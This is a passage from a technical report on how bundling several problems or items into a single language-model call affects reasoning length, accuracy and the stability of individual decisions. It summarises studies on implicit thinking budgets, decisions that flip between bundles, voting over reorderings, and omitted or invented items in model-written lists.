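Let T(k) be the number of reasoning tokens that a problem receives in a bundle of k problems, and T(1) the number it receives alone. Li and colleagues found that

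T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ

with a median exponent m of −0.54 across models and datasets. This is a power law: multiplying the bundle size by a given factor always reduces the reasoning per problem by the same proportion. At k = 10 the ratio is 10 to the power −0.54, or 0.29, so a problem that took 8,000 tokens alone gets about 2,300.

The table applies the formula to such a problem. The last two columns use the median exponents of R1 Llama 8B, an older model trained on R1's traces, and of Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open model in the study.

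| Bundle size | Median, m = −0.54 | R1 Llama 8B, m = −0.68 | Qwen3.8 27B, m = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 4,400 | 3,800 | 6,800 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 1,700 | 5,700 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 5,100 |

Li and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget, because the prompt sets no limit and the models had plenty of room left. With an exponent of −0.54, total reasoning still grows with the bundle, reaching about 23,000 tokens for ten such problems, compared with 80,000 in separate calls. If the total were fixed, the exponent would be −1 and each of the ten problems would get 800 tokens.

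The formula is only approximate. Exponents ranged from −0.88 to −0.04, and the curve may be steeper at the start than the formula predicts. For a bundle of two, the formula predicts a cut of 31%, but Deng and colleagues measured about 50%. For eight problems, it predicts 67%, which is close to their results. Li and colleagues tested no bundles smaller than three problems, so they could not have seen a sharp drop at two.

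### Why long problems fail first

The models cut their reasoning by roughly the same proportion on every problem, but problems with long traces in single-item calls usually lost far more accuracy than those with short ones.

Li and colleagues propose that a larger share of the reasoning in short traces is spare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens about an easy problem but needs only 200 to solve it, and writes 8,000 about a hard problem but needs 4,000. In a bundle of ten, the easy problem gets about 290 tokens, which is enough. The hard problem still gets eight times as much, about 2,300 tokens, but that is less than the 4,000 needed, so the model fails to solve it.

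To test whether less reasoning alone could cause such failures, the researchers returned to single-item calls and cut each trace off at roughly the length it had in a bundle. Problems with long traces again had the largest losses. The losses were larger than in bundles, presumably because a model stopped midway cannot plan a shorter solution.

This experiment shows that lost reasoning is enough to produce the pattern, even with no neighbours in the prompt. It does not rule out other harm from neighbours. Problems with long traces also tend to be harder, and a model that can barely solve a problem may fail after any disturbance.

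Training can change how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning gets shorter. Li and colleagues compared three training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Its reasoning shrank at similar rates at all three stages, but the final version, trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lost much less accuracy for the same reduction.

Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points of accuracy on bundles of ten GPQA problems, each of which it had solved alone in three out of three attempts. On the full GPQA set in bundles of six, it lost only 0.9 points, from 89.5% to 88.7%. The smaller bundle may explain part of this difference. The choice of problems also matters, because accuracy can hardly rise on problems that a model almost always solves alone. On the full set, a model can also solve some problems that it usually gets wrong alone, and these gains can offset losses on other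 problems.

### Grouping problems by how fragile they are

Li and colleagues call a problem fragile if a model's accuracy on it falls when it is bundled with others. For a given model, the same problems tended to be fragile at every bundle size, with an average correlation of 0.81 between sizes. The correlation between models was 0.24, though it was 0.56 for two Qwen3 models with the same training recipe. These figures include a correction for measurement noise, so the raw correlations were lower. A list of fragile problems made with one model is therefore of little use for another.

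Because fragility is stable within a model, Li and colleagues could use it to choose bundle sizes. They put robust problems in large bundles and fragile ones in small bundles or single-item calls, aiming for an average loss of at most half a point. The table compares this method with random bundles of six. Changes are relative to single-item calls and averaged over the models. Accuracy is in percentage points, and token counts include the final answers.

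| Dataset | Tokens per problem alone | Random: accuracy | Random: tokens | Grouped: accuracy | Grouped: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5,802 | −10.5 | −61% | +0.2 | −33% |
| MATH-500 | 3,329 | −5.7 | −42% | −0.2 | −10% |
| Integrals | 2,416 | −2.5 | −61% | −0.3 | −15% |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 1,188 | −7.5 | −68% | −0.2 | −52% |
| GSM8K | 952 | −2.3 | −57% | −0.4 | −51% |
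| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 503 | +2.4 | −68% | +3.1 | −68% |
| OneWordQA (simple facts) | 349 | +1.9 | −63% | +1.8 | −74% |

Grouping saved 43% of tokens on average and kept accuracy at least as high as in single-item calls. On AIME it saved almost nothing, because accuracy fell too much on nearly every problem, even in bundles of three. With Claude Opus 5 on GPQA, grouping saved 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while random bundles of six saved 18% and lowered it by 0.9.

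These savings leave out the work of finding the fragile problems. For the open models, the researchers ran each problem ten times alone and ten times at every bundle size, and they needed the correct answers to score the results. Someone who already had those results and answers would have no reason to run the problems again. The 43% is therefore what good grouping could save if the fragile problems were known in advance.

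Li and colleagues trained a simple program to predict fragility from a problem's text, so that the method could be used on new problems. With its predictions, grouping saved 31% of tokens, and the average loss on each dataset was at most half a point. Most of the saving came from the easy datasets. On GPQA, grouping saved only 9%, and with Claude Opus 5 it saved almost nothing and lost 2 points.

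Trace length would be a cheaper guide. A user could run a sample of each type of problem in single-item calls and bundle only the types with short traces. The results above suggest that this would avoid many of the losses, but Li and colleagues did not test this rule. It would also miss some problems that are prone to errors in bundles, since MMLU-Redux exam questions have fairly short traces and still lost 7.5 points in random bundles.

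### How far this explains the conflicting results

The implicit budget explains much of the disagreement between *REST*, by Pan and colleagues, and *Reasoning Under Constraint*, by Srivastava and colleagues. The largest losses in *REST* were on competition maths and programming, which need long traces. *Reasoning Under Constraint* did not include AIME, and many of its benchmarks needed much less reasoning, such as joining letters, counting objects or answering yes-or-no questions. On the datasets Li and colleagues tested that needed little reasoning, most models also became slightly more accurate in bundles, which fits the idea that they overthink easy questions.

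The two studies roughly agree on GSM8K, an easy benchmark that both used. R1's accuracy fell from 96.2% on single problems to 95.8% in bundles of 12 in one study, and from 98% to 96% in bundles of 15 in the other. The reported fall in reasoning is also plausible, despite the doubts about the token counts, because an exponent of −0.54 predicts a 77% cut at 15 problems and Srivastava and colleagues reported 76%.

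If the model has an implicit budget, bundling should lower accuracy on GPQA, whose problems have long traces, but the published results conflict. Pan and colleagues found that R1's accuracy fell from 70.2% on single items to 60.7% in bundles of five. Srivastava and colleagues found that it rose from 80% on single items to 84% in bundles of five and 91% in bundles of 15. Timeouts in the single-item calls or the small sample might explain the gain, but the published results are not enough to tell.

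A steady reduction in reasoning also doesn't explain why R1 skipped problems altogether. The prompts may have made a difference. Both studies labelled the problems, but Pan and colleagues only told the models to answer them one by one. Li and colleagues also told the models to name each problem's label as they reached it, and the models did so for every problem in 99.5% of the traces. On AIME, however, about a tenth of Li and colleagues' outputs were unreadable, mostly because the model had returned too few answers. Running both prompts on the same model would show how much skipping better instructions can prevent.

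The newest models in these studies lose less accuracy. In random bundles of six GPQA problems, the three models trained on R1's traces lost between 13 and 26 points, Qwen3.8 27B lost 4, and Claude Opus 5 lost 0.9. Qwen3.8 27B also spent about as much reasoning on late slots as on early ones. Li and colleagues suspect training is responsible, but they do not know what makes models shorten their reasoning. Even when accuracy doesn't drop, a shorter trace gives a checker less to read.

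## Does an answer depend on the item's position and neighbours?

A task is separable if every item gets the same answer in any position and with any neighbours. Accuracy is a poor test of separability because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions about 1,000 items, then decides again with the items shuffled into new bundles. If 75 decisions go from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 15% of the decisions have changed.

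Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two such runs, and b the share of items that both runs get wrong. For yes-or-no decisions,

flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

Chen and colleagues saw no change in overall success when they reshuffled their bundles, but individual answers may still have changed. Two runs with 20% errors each can agree on every item, if they make the same errors, or differ on as many as 40% of items, if they have no errors in common.

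Flips may hardly affect an estimate of how many comments are complaints, but they matter more to a student whose answer is graded correct in one bundle and only partly correct in another.

### Voting over reordered bundles

*BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) rotated the items in each bundle so that every item appeared once in every position. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and accuracy varied widely from position to position. One question was whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament, and the passage described it as a book of the Old Testament. Over five orderings, the model answered yes when this item was in positions 1, 6 and 12 and no when it was in positions 4 and 8. The decline that Pan and colleagues found for later maths problems is also a position effect.

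To reduce such effects, Lin and colleagues ran each bundle several times in different orders and took the majority answer for each item. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 320 of the yes-or-no questions.

| Bundle size | One order | Five orders | Nine orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | – | – |
| 16 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| 32 | 87.8% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 64 | 72.8% | 82.8% | 86.3% |

At a bundle size of 64, voting recovered most of the lost accuracy but left a gap of more than four points. The small differences in the table mean little, since one question is worth 0.3 points. Voting helped the weaker model less. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether one sentence follows from another in bundles of 32, it scored 71.8% with either one order or nine, compared with 84.4% in single-item calls.

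A majority vote makes the model's more frequent answer even more likely to be chosen, whether it is right or wrong. If a model gets an item right in 60% of orders, the majority of nine independent votes is right 73% of the time. That falls to 27% if the model gets the item right in only 40% of orders.

Nine rounds could use more input tokens than single-item calls. To use fewer, Lin and colleagues asked the model to mark the answers it was confident about, and they stopped voting on an item after two identical, confident answers in a row. In bundles of 32, GPT-4 then reached 90.9% after five rounds with 28% of the input tokens that single-item calls needed. That comparison assumes no caching, so it counts the instructions in full for every call.

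### Shuffling 2,000 items into new bundles

Lin and colleagues judged voting by its accuracy. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar instead counted how many individual decisions changed. They used three tasks with 2,000 items each: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short answers to science questions, and predicting a customer's star rating from the review's text. The models rated each item on a scale, and the researchers converted each rating into a yes-or-no decision on whether the comment was harmful, the answer was fully correct, or the review had at least four stars.

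Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated each item alone in a call. They also rated every item three times in random bundles of 25, with the items reshuffled each time. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random word choice could not cause ratings to flip.

A model that changes its decisions after a shuffle may simply be sensitive to any change in the prompt. To measure this, Xie and Alanwar kept the bundles as they were and made trivial changes, either renaming the item ids from "c0" to "m0" and so on, or rewording the instruction. They also processed the same prompts one at a time instead of in groups, to measure how grouping affects rounding on the processor. The table compares flips between two shuffles with flips from whichever of these three changes had the largest effect.

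| Model | Harm: new bundles | Harm: trivial change | Grading: new bundles | Grading: trivial change | Stars: new bundles | Stars: trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
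| GLM-4 9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

On harm and grading, new bundles flipped 11% to 22% of decisions, two to three times as many as the trivial changes did. Rounding alone flipped 0.5% to 2.1%.

One student, asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." Human graders marked the answer correct. Qwen3 4B also graded it correct, with a probability of 97%, when it was the only item in the call. In three random bundles, the model graded it partly correct twice and correct once. In one of the two bundles where the grade was "partly correct", renaming the ids or rewording the instruction did not change it.

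Star ratings were much more stable, probably because the text of a review usually shows whether the customer was satisfied. Still, new bundles changed the exact number of stars for 16% to 21% of reviews. Most of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the four-star line, so a user who needs the exact rating would see far more changes than the table shows.

A model's confidence when it judged an item alone did not reliably show whether that item was safe to bundle. On harm and grading, items the model had been unsure about alone (a probability between 10% and 90%) flipped 14% to 38% of the time, depending on the model and task. Items it had been sure about still flipped 6% to 21% of the time.

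Smaller bundles helped only a little. With five items per call, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from the single-item decisions, compared with 12% to 23% with 50 items per call.

Xie and Alanwar repeated the harm and grading tests with four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. New bundles flipped 6% to 15% of the models' decisions, 4 to 9 percentage points more than the trivial changes did.

### Why accuracy checks miss these flips

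Xie and Alanwar compared the models' levels with human labels using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen item people labelled positive scores higher than a randomly chosen item they labelled negative, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

For the five smaller models, bundling changed AUROC on harm and grading by −0.033 to +0.010. Some of these changes were larger than chance would explain, but a team that checked only AUROC would probably have accepted most of them.

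AUROC also does not reflect changes in strictness, because it depends only on how the items rank. Gemma 4 E4B judged 49% of comments harmful in single-item calls but only 31% in bundles. Granite's share fell from 59% to 43%. In a separate sample of comments that target people's race, the share Gemma flagged fell from 58% in single-item calls to 35% in bundles, while GLM-4's rose from 49% to 55%. Switching to bundled calls could therefore make a moderation system remove more or less racist abuse, depending on the model.

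For the four larger models, AUROC on harm rose by 0.011 to 0.057 with bundling. These models had rated many comments at the same level in single-item calls, and such ties lower AUROC. New bundles still flipped 8% to 15% of these models' decisions on harm, but a team that compared only AUROC would miss this and conclude that bundling helped.

### How often an unstable item flips

Let p be the share of all possible bundles in which a model says yes to an item. If the item appears in two independent random bundles, the model says yes and then no with probability p(1 − p), and no and then yes with the same probability. The chance of a flip is therefore

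2p(1 − p).

An item with p = 0.9 flips 18% of the time, and one with p = 0.5 flips half the time. Only items with p = 0 or p = 1 never flip, so a flip rate of zero across all items means the decisions are separable.

The flip rate between two shuffles understates how many items depend on their bundle. Suppose that, of 1,000 items, 700 always get the same decision, 200 get one decision 90% of the time and the other 10%, and 100 get each decision half the time. Between two shuffles, we would expect 36 + 50 = 86 items to flip, or 8.6%, even though 300 items, or 30%, are unstable. Xie and Alanwar compared each item's decisions across six bundles on harm and grading, and found that 25% to 50% of the items did not get the same decision every time.

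### Order, slot and neighbours

Putting an item in a new random bundle changes its slot, its neighbours and their order. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar made other versions of each bundle that changed only some of the three. The table shows the average flip rates over the five smaller models on harm and grading.

| Version | New order | New slot | New neighbours | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
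| Same slot, other items reordered | yes | no | no | 10.8% |
| Whole bundle reordered | yes | yes | no | 13.6% |
| Same slot, new neighbours | yes | no | yes | 13.1% |
| New random bundle | yes | yes | yes | 14.8% |

The flip rate splits into parts because, for a decision coded as 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), exactly half the chance of a flip. Variances from independent influences add up, so subtraction isolates each part:

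- **Order of the neighbours:** 10.8 points, the flips that remain when the slot and the neighbours stay the same.
- **Slot:** 14.8 − 13.1 = 1.7 points.
- **Membership**, meaning which items are the neighbours: 14.8 − 13.6 = 1.2 points.
- **Interaction:** the remaining 1.1 points, which arise because the effect of a slot depends on the neighbours and vice versa.

Nearly three quarters of the flips therefore come from reordering the same 24 neighbours while the item itself stays in place. Reordering them changes which ones the model has already answered when it reaches the item. The figure for order is less certain than the others because Xie and Alanwar held only five slots fixed in each bundle and weighted the results to represent all 25. The figure also includes the small effect of rounding.

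Decisions were most stable for items in the first slot. When the other items changed order, 4.0% of first-slot decisions flipped, compared with 10% to 12% in the other slots tested. When the model answers the first item, it has all the other items in its input but has not yet answered any of them.

### Why a small influence flips many decisions

Xie and Alanwar explain the contrast between stable AUROC and frequent flips with a threshold model. It assumes that each item has a hidden score

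z = μ + c,

where μ is the item's average over all bundles and c is the amount that a particular bundle adds or subtracts. The decision is yes if z is above a threshold. Let D be the share of the total variance of z that comes from c. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the median, so that half the decisions are yes, then two random bundles give different decisions with probability

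arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π.

The flip rate is 4.5% for D = 1%, 9.0% for D = 4%, and 14.4% for D = 10%. Multiplying the variance by four doubles the flip rate.

The square root appears because an item can flip only if its average is close enough to the threshold for a bundle to push it across. Doubling the size of the typical push brings about twice as many items close enough to flip, but it quadruples the variance, which is the square of that size.

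The loss in AUROC stays small because it is roughly proportional to D itself. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 on equal numbers of positive and negative items, with a threshold midway between the two groups. If bundles supply 10% of the variance within each group, AUROC falls only to about 0.79, while around 12% of the decisions flip.

Xie and Alanwar estimated D at 6% to 24% on harm and grading. They estimated it at under 1% on star ratings, which corresponds to the 3% to 4% of decisions that flipped.

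The threshold model did well on patterns it was not fitted to. For example, it predicted the share of items with mixed decisions over six bundles to within 0.4 points on average. It is still an approximation. If one hidden score determined every level on the harm scale, D would be the same at every threshold, but the estimates of D differed by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8.

### What voting cannot remove

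Xie and Alanwar also tested the voting method from *BatchPrompt*. They shuffled the items into bundles twice, ran every bundle in nine orders, and compared the majority decisions from the two shuffles. The table gives averages over the five smaller models on harm and grading.

| Orders per bundle | Decisions that differ between shuffles | Share of the original flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 100% |
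| 3 | 10.7% | 74% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 64% |
| 9 | 8.1% | 56% |

After nine orders, 52% to 60% of the flips remained, depending on the model and task.

Part of the reason is that an item keeps the same neighbours in all nine orders. Voting averages out the effects of order and slot, but not the effect of bundle membership, which is the same in every vote. In these runs, membership accounted for 11% to 22% of the variance between bundles. According to the threshold model, 4.5% to 8.9% of decisions would still differ between shuffles however many orders the user tried.

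Voting would reduce flips slowly even if batch membership had no effect. Averaging nine independent scores divides the variance by nine, but flips depend on its square root, so about a third of them would remain. A majority vote removes fewer flips than averaging because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Xie and Alanwar calculate that nine votes would leave 42% to 45% of the flips if membership had no effect.

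Running a bundle in nine orders also costs nine times as much as running it in one. In the earlier example, with the instruction cached at a tenth of the normal price, a bundle of 25 costs the equivalent of 58 full-price input tokens per item in one order and 522 in nine. The model also has to write every answer nine times. A single-item call costs the equivalent of 250 tokens, and there are no neighbours to influence the answer.

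### Through the texts or through the earlier answers?

To test whether the neighbours' texts or the earlier answers affect the next answer, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote the level for a chosen item. They edited the text up to that point and looked at how the next-token probabilities changed. They did this for 200 items per task, placing each item once in the 13th slot and once in the last. The table shows how many harm and grading decisions changed.

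| Edit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Replace the earlier answers with those from another bundle | 7–23% |
| Replace the neighbours' texts with those from another bundle | 9–26% |
| Replace both | 9–22% |
| Shuffle the model's own earlier answers | 5–19% |
| Lower every earlier answer by one level where possible | 8–54% |
| Replace the earlier answers with the model's single-item answers | 2–12% |

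Both channels, the texts and the answers, affect the model's next decision. In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, replacing both had a smaller effect than replacing either alone. If the channels worked separately, replacing both should usually have had a larger effect. One explanation is that replacing only one leaves answers that do not fit the texts, and this mismatch may itself disturb the next decision. The ranges for the separate edits may therefore overstate each channel's effect in an ordinary bundle.

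Cheng and colleagues suspected that mistakes can spread through a bundle, and the effect of earlier answers on later ones supports this. Instructions written inside one item can also affect the answers to the others.

### A different answer is not always a worse one

An item's decision can change from one bundle to another, and its most common decision across bundles may also differ from its decision in a single-item call. To measure this, Xie and Alanwar put every item into 15 random bundles. On average over the five smaller models on harm and grading, the decision from one bundle differed from the single-item decision on 16.0% of items, and the majority decision over all 15 bundles differed on 12.6%. Voting over different bundles averages out the effect of which other items share the bundle, but it cannot remove a consistent difference between bundled and single-item calls.

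Some of this difference arises because bundling changes how strictly the model judges items. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that bundled and single-item calls gave the same number of positive decisions, the disagreement fell to 10.4%.

The single-item decision is not necessarily right. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority of the 15 bundles matched the human label on more than half of the items where it disagreed with the single-item call, and in one combination it matched on 83% of them. With the thresholds adjusted, the single-item decision differed from the majority of 13 bundles on 10.4% of items, about as often as one bundle differed from the majority of 13 others (11.0%).

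An advantage of single-item calls is that two students who give the same answer get the same grade, regardless of who else is in the data. But rewording the instruction still flipped 3% to 8% of single-item decisions on harm and grading.

### Screening studies for literature reviews

The main experiments by Xie and Alanwar used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) tested a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The models screened the titles and abstracts of 6,642 studies for inclusion in five software-engineering reviews. Bundling 20 studies into one call, instead of sending each separately, changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review.

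In one review, only 71 of 2,048 studies were relevant. Bundling raised Llama's F2 score, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding the relevant studies, from 0.37 to 0.46. But it improved 29 decisions and made 85 worse. The published counts imply that the 29 were relevant studies Llama had missed before, and that the 85 were 13 relevant studies it no longer found and 72 irrelevant ones it added. That may be a good trade for a reviewer who wants to miss as little as possible, but the 13 lost studies can't be seen from the F2 score alone.

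Whether bundling made Llama include more or fewer studies depended on how many were relevant. In the four reviews where at most 17% of studies were relevant, bundling raised the share Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, the share fell by 25.3 points. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may drift towards including a moderate share of each bundle, but this is a hypothesis because only one review was balanced.

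Telling the models the true share of relevant studies did not correct the drift. Llama's 6,642 bundled decisions were identical with and without this information. This is odd because the same sentence changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions in single-item calls, and it may never have reached the bundled prompts. With GPT-5-mini, the sentence changed 0.9% to 9.3% of bundled decisions, so much of the difference between that model's bundled and single-item decisions may come from its general instability. Hida and colleagues could not separate this instability from the effect of bundling because they ran each condition only once, with one arrangement of the bundles.

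Xie and Alanwar did make this comparison for one commercial system that moderates Chinese video comments in groups of 16. On two public test sets, moving from single comments to groups changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions. Running the same groups a second time changed only 1.7% and 1.5% of decisions.

### Training a model to ignore the order

Search systems often have a model score several documents in one prompt and keep those above a threshold. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, trained Qwen3 4B for this in five ways. Each search had 100 candidate documents, which the model scored in bundles of 20. The five versions ranked documents almost equally well, scoring 0.449 to 0.459 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system orders its top ten results.

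The versions differed much more in how consistently they kept the same documents. Frohmann and colleagues shuffled the candidates and compared the sets that passed the threshold, dividing the number of documents in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.66 for the least stable version to 0.84 for the most stable. When they repeated the scoring without changing the order, the overlap was 0.985, so rounding explains little of the difference. Shuffling 100 candidates also changes which ones are bundled together, so these figures include the effect of neighbours.

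The most stable version came from a method called order-consistency training. During training, the model scores the same bundle in two orders, and the method penalises it for any difference. For a document d with scores s₁ and s₂ in the two orders, average score s̄ and target score y, the quantity to minimise is the average over documents of

(s₁ − y)² + λ · ½[(s₁ − s̄)² + (s₂ − s̄)²].

The first term keeps the scores accurate. Without it, the model could satisfy the second term by giving every document the same score. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts.

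One pass with the trained model was more stable than averaging the untrained model's scores over ten shuffles, which gave an overlap of 0.71. The training reduces the dependence on order but does not remove it, and it requires access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best ranking score in this comparison, 0.468, but its overlap was only 0.71. Some of that instability arises because GPT-5.4 does not always give the same grades when the same prompt is rerun. In a small check on three searches, it repeated 96% of its grades.

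How ties were broken also affected GPT-5.4's results. In another test, it scored ten passages per question, and a second model answered the question from the five best. Nearly half of the pairs of passages had equal scores. Shuffling the passages changed 20.0% of the final answers when the program left tied passages in prompt order, but only 9.4% when it broke ties by a rule that ignored prompt order. Anyone who ranks items by a model's scores can avoid these extra changes by breaking ties with a fixed id.

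None of these three 2026 studies tested a current frontier model, so the flip rate of the strongest models is unknown. A user can measure it without labelled data by sending the same items in two random sets of bundles, then sending one of the sets again unchanged. If the two sets differ on 12% of decisions and the repeat differs from its first run on 2%, most of the flips come from the change in bundles.

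## Are answers left out, made up or attached to the wrong item?

An item whose answer flips still gets an answer. A bundled call can also omit items, invent items or attach answers to the wrong items. Whether a user can notice these errors depends partly on the request. In the shop's four messages, 1 and 4 are complaints. The table shows five requests about these messages and what happens with each if the model overlooks message 4.

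| Request | Correct output | Output without message 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Label every message | Four ids, each with a label | Three ids, each with a label |
| List the ids under each label | Complaint: 1, 4; praise: 2; question: 3 | Complaint: 1; praise: 2; question: 3 |
| Put the messages in order of urgency | Four ids | Three ids |
| List the complaints | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Count the complaints | 2 | 1 |

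With the first three requests, every message has to appear in the output, so a program can detect a missing one. With the last two, faulty output looks as complete as correct output. If message 4 is missing from a list of complaints, the model may have judged it to be praise, never considered it, or lost it while writing the list. Labelling each message doesn't stop the model from misjudging one, but it lets the user tell a misjudged message from a forgotten one.

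### Labelling and selecting in older models

Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, compared asking models to label items with asking them to select items. They tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on six classification datasets with up to 100 items per call. They added further tests in *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (2025). The models are now old, but the comparison is direct because both requests used the same items.

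On average, the models got 75.5% of items right in single-item calls and 72.3% when they labelled every item in a bundle. Accuracy was 12.1 points lower than in bundled labelling when they instead had to list the ids under each label in one call, and 32.0 points lower when each list had its own call. There was a gap even with three or five items.

An item counted as right only if its id appeared under the correct label and no other. A model that lists ids under each label can put an id under two labels or leave it out, which can't happen when it gives each item one label. Wang and colleagues found that both errors were almost always more common when the lists came from separate calls. A model that writes all the lists in one output can take account of the ids it has already used.

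The scoring may explain part of the 32-point gap. Suppose a task has two labels and each list is right about 72.3% of the items. If the errors in the two lists are independent, both lists are right about only 52% of the items, a drop of 20 points even though the model classifies the items no worse than before. A user who needs only one of the lists would not see this drop.

To check whether the models just had trouble listing ids, Wang and colleagues replaced each news article with its correct label and asked for the ids again. Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then listed the right ids nearly every time. They could also classify texts, but they did worse when they had to classify texts and list ids at once.

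Labelling the items first and then writing the lists helped some models. In bundles of ten, GPT-4 scored 81.9% with labels, 78.8% with all the lists in one call, and 81.8% when it labelled the items before writing the lists. Mixtral, a weaker model, did worse with this method. On one dataset, two worked examples in the prompt lowered labelling accuracy so much that listing scored higher.

### Listing words and judging them one at a time

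Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, separated the effect of listing from the effect of bundling. They gave models lists of 15 English words and a simple test, such as whether a word contains a double letter or ends in "s". A program can work out the correct answers, so the labels aren't in dispute. The table shows F1 scores for three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | List the qualifying words | Say yes or no to every word, in one call | Judge each word in its own call |
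|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.475 | 0.590 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.483 | 0.714 | 0.718 |

Bundling the words barely lowered the largest model's accuracy when it answered for every word, but having it list only the qualifying words lowered accuracy by 0.231. Both bundling and listing lowered the two smaller models' accuracy.

Letter tests are hard for language models, which read tokens rather than letters, and even the scores for single words are low. But the pattern was similar with numbers. The 7B and 72B models made virtually no mistakes when they judged whether a single number was, for example, even or prime, but their lists of such numbers had F1 scores of only 0.70 and 0.79.

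In another test, the researchers asked the models for a JSON object that marked every word as true or false. Compared with a free list, this raised the F1 score from 0.207 to 0.300 for the 3B model, from 0.343 to 0.364 for the 7B model and from 0.396 to 0.528 for the 14B model. The 7B model returned unreadable JSON in 12% of cases, which probably lowered its score. All three models still did much better when they judged each word in its own call.

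The models also listed words that were not in the prompt. These words accounted for 42% of the 3B model's output, 5% of the 7B model's and 1% of the 14B model's. Omissions, however, did not become rare as the models grew. When the researchers made the word choice more random, a single list from the 72B model contained 54% of the qualifying words on average, and sixteen lists pooled together contained 84%.

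Stronger models nearly close the gap if they can reason first. The next table shows F1 scores for two commercial models on the letter tests, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low.

| Model | Listing, no reasoning | Judging, no reasoning | Listing, reasoning | Judging, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

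When GPT-5.1 uses reasoning, the difference is within the margin of error. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* suggests that the model can use its reasoning to check the words one by one before it writes the list. This amounts to labelling each word first, and it may work less well on lists longer than the 15 words tested, because models usually reason less about each item as the bundle grows.

When the criterion is mechanical, an easier solution is to have the model write code that applies it. The three smaller models wrote the test as a short Python function, and running it on the words gave F1 scores of 0.978 or higher. This doesn't help with complaints or political stances, which no short program can reliably recognise.

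### Do lists contain too little or too much?

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes omission as the main error when models write lists. One of its tasks clearly supports this. Qwen2.5 14B had to list every whole number in a range that satisfied a rule, such as being divisible by 3 or by 5. The correct lists had about ten numbers each. The model found 92.6% of the correct numbers, and 98.7% of the numbers it listed were correct, so it left out about six correct numbers for every wrong one it included.

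In the letter tests, however, a list can be nearly the right length even though most of its words are wrong. In one version, Qwen2.5 7B listed 5.5 words on average when 4.9 qualified, and its F1 score was 0.417. These averages imply that only about 2.2 of the listed words were right, so the model left out roughly 2.7 words and added 3.3 wrong ones.

The paper also reports results from practical use of a system in which ten models wrote school tests. Each fill-in question needed a key listing every acceptable answer. Among the 2,586 fill-in questions that failed, a grading model attributed 316 failures to acceptable answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it, a ratio of about 10 to 1.

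This ratio is weak evidence about omissions. When the grading model rechecked the failed fill-in questions, it confirmed only 25% of its own verdicts, and no independent grader checked the diagnoses. The system had also put each answer key through an automatic review that removed wrong answers more readily than it found missing ones, so the ratio may reflect the review as much as the original writing. Writing an answer key also differs from selecting items, because the prompt does not contain the candidate answers.

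Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, mostly found extra answers rather than missing ones. They gave GPT-4.1 the names of 43 US presidents and asked it to pick those who met a condition and list them in the order they served. When the condition was a first name starting with A, B or C, the model picked exactly the right eight in only 2 of 100 attempts. It seldom missed a name but often added one, typically a president whose surname starts with B, such as Biden or Bush.

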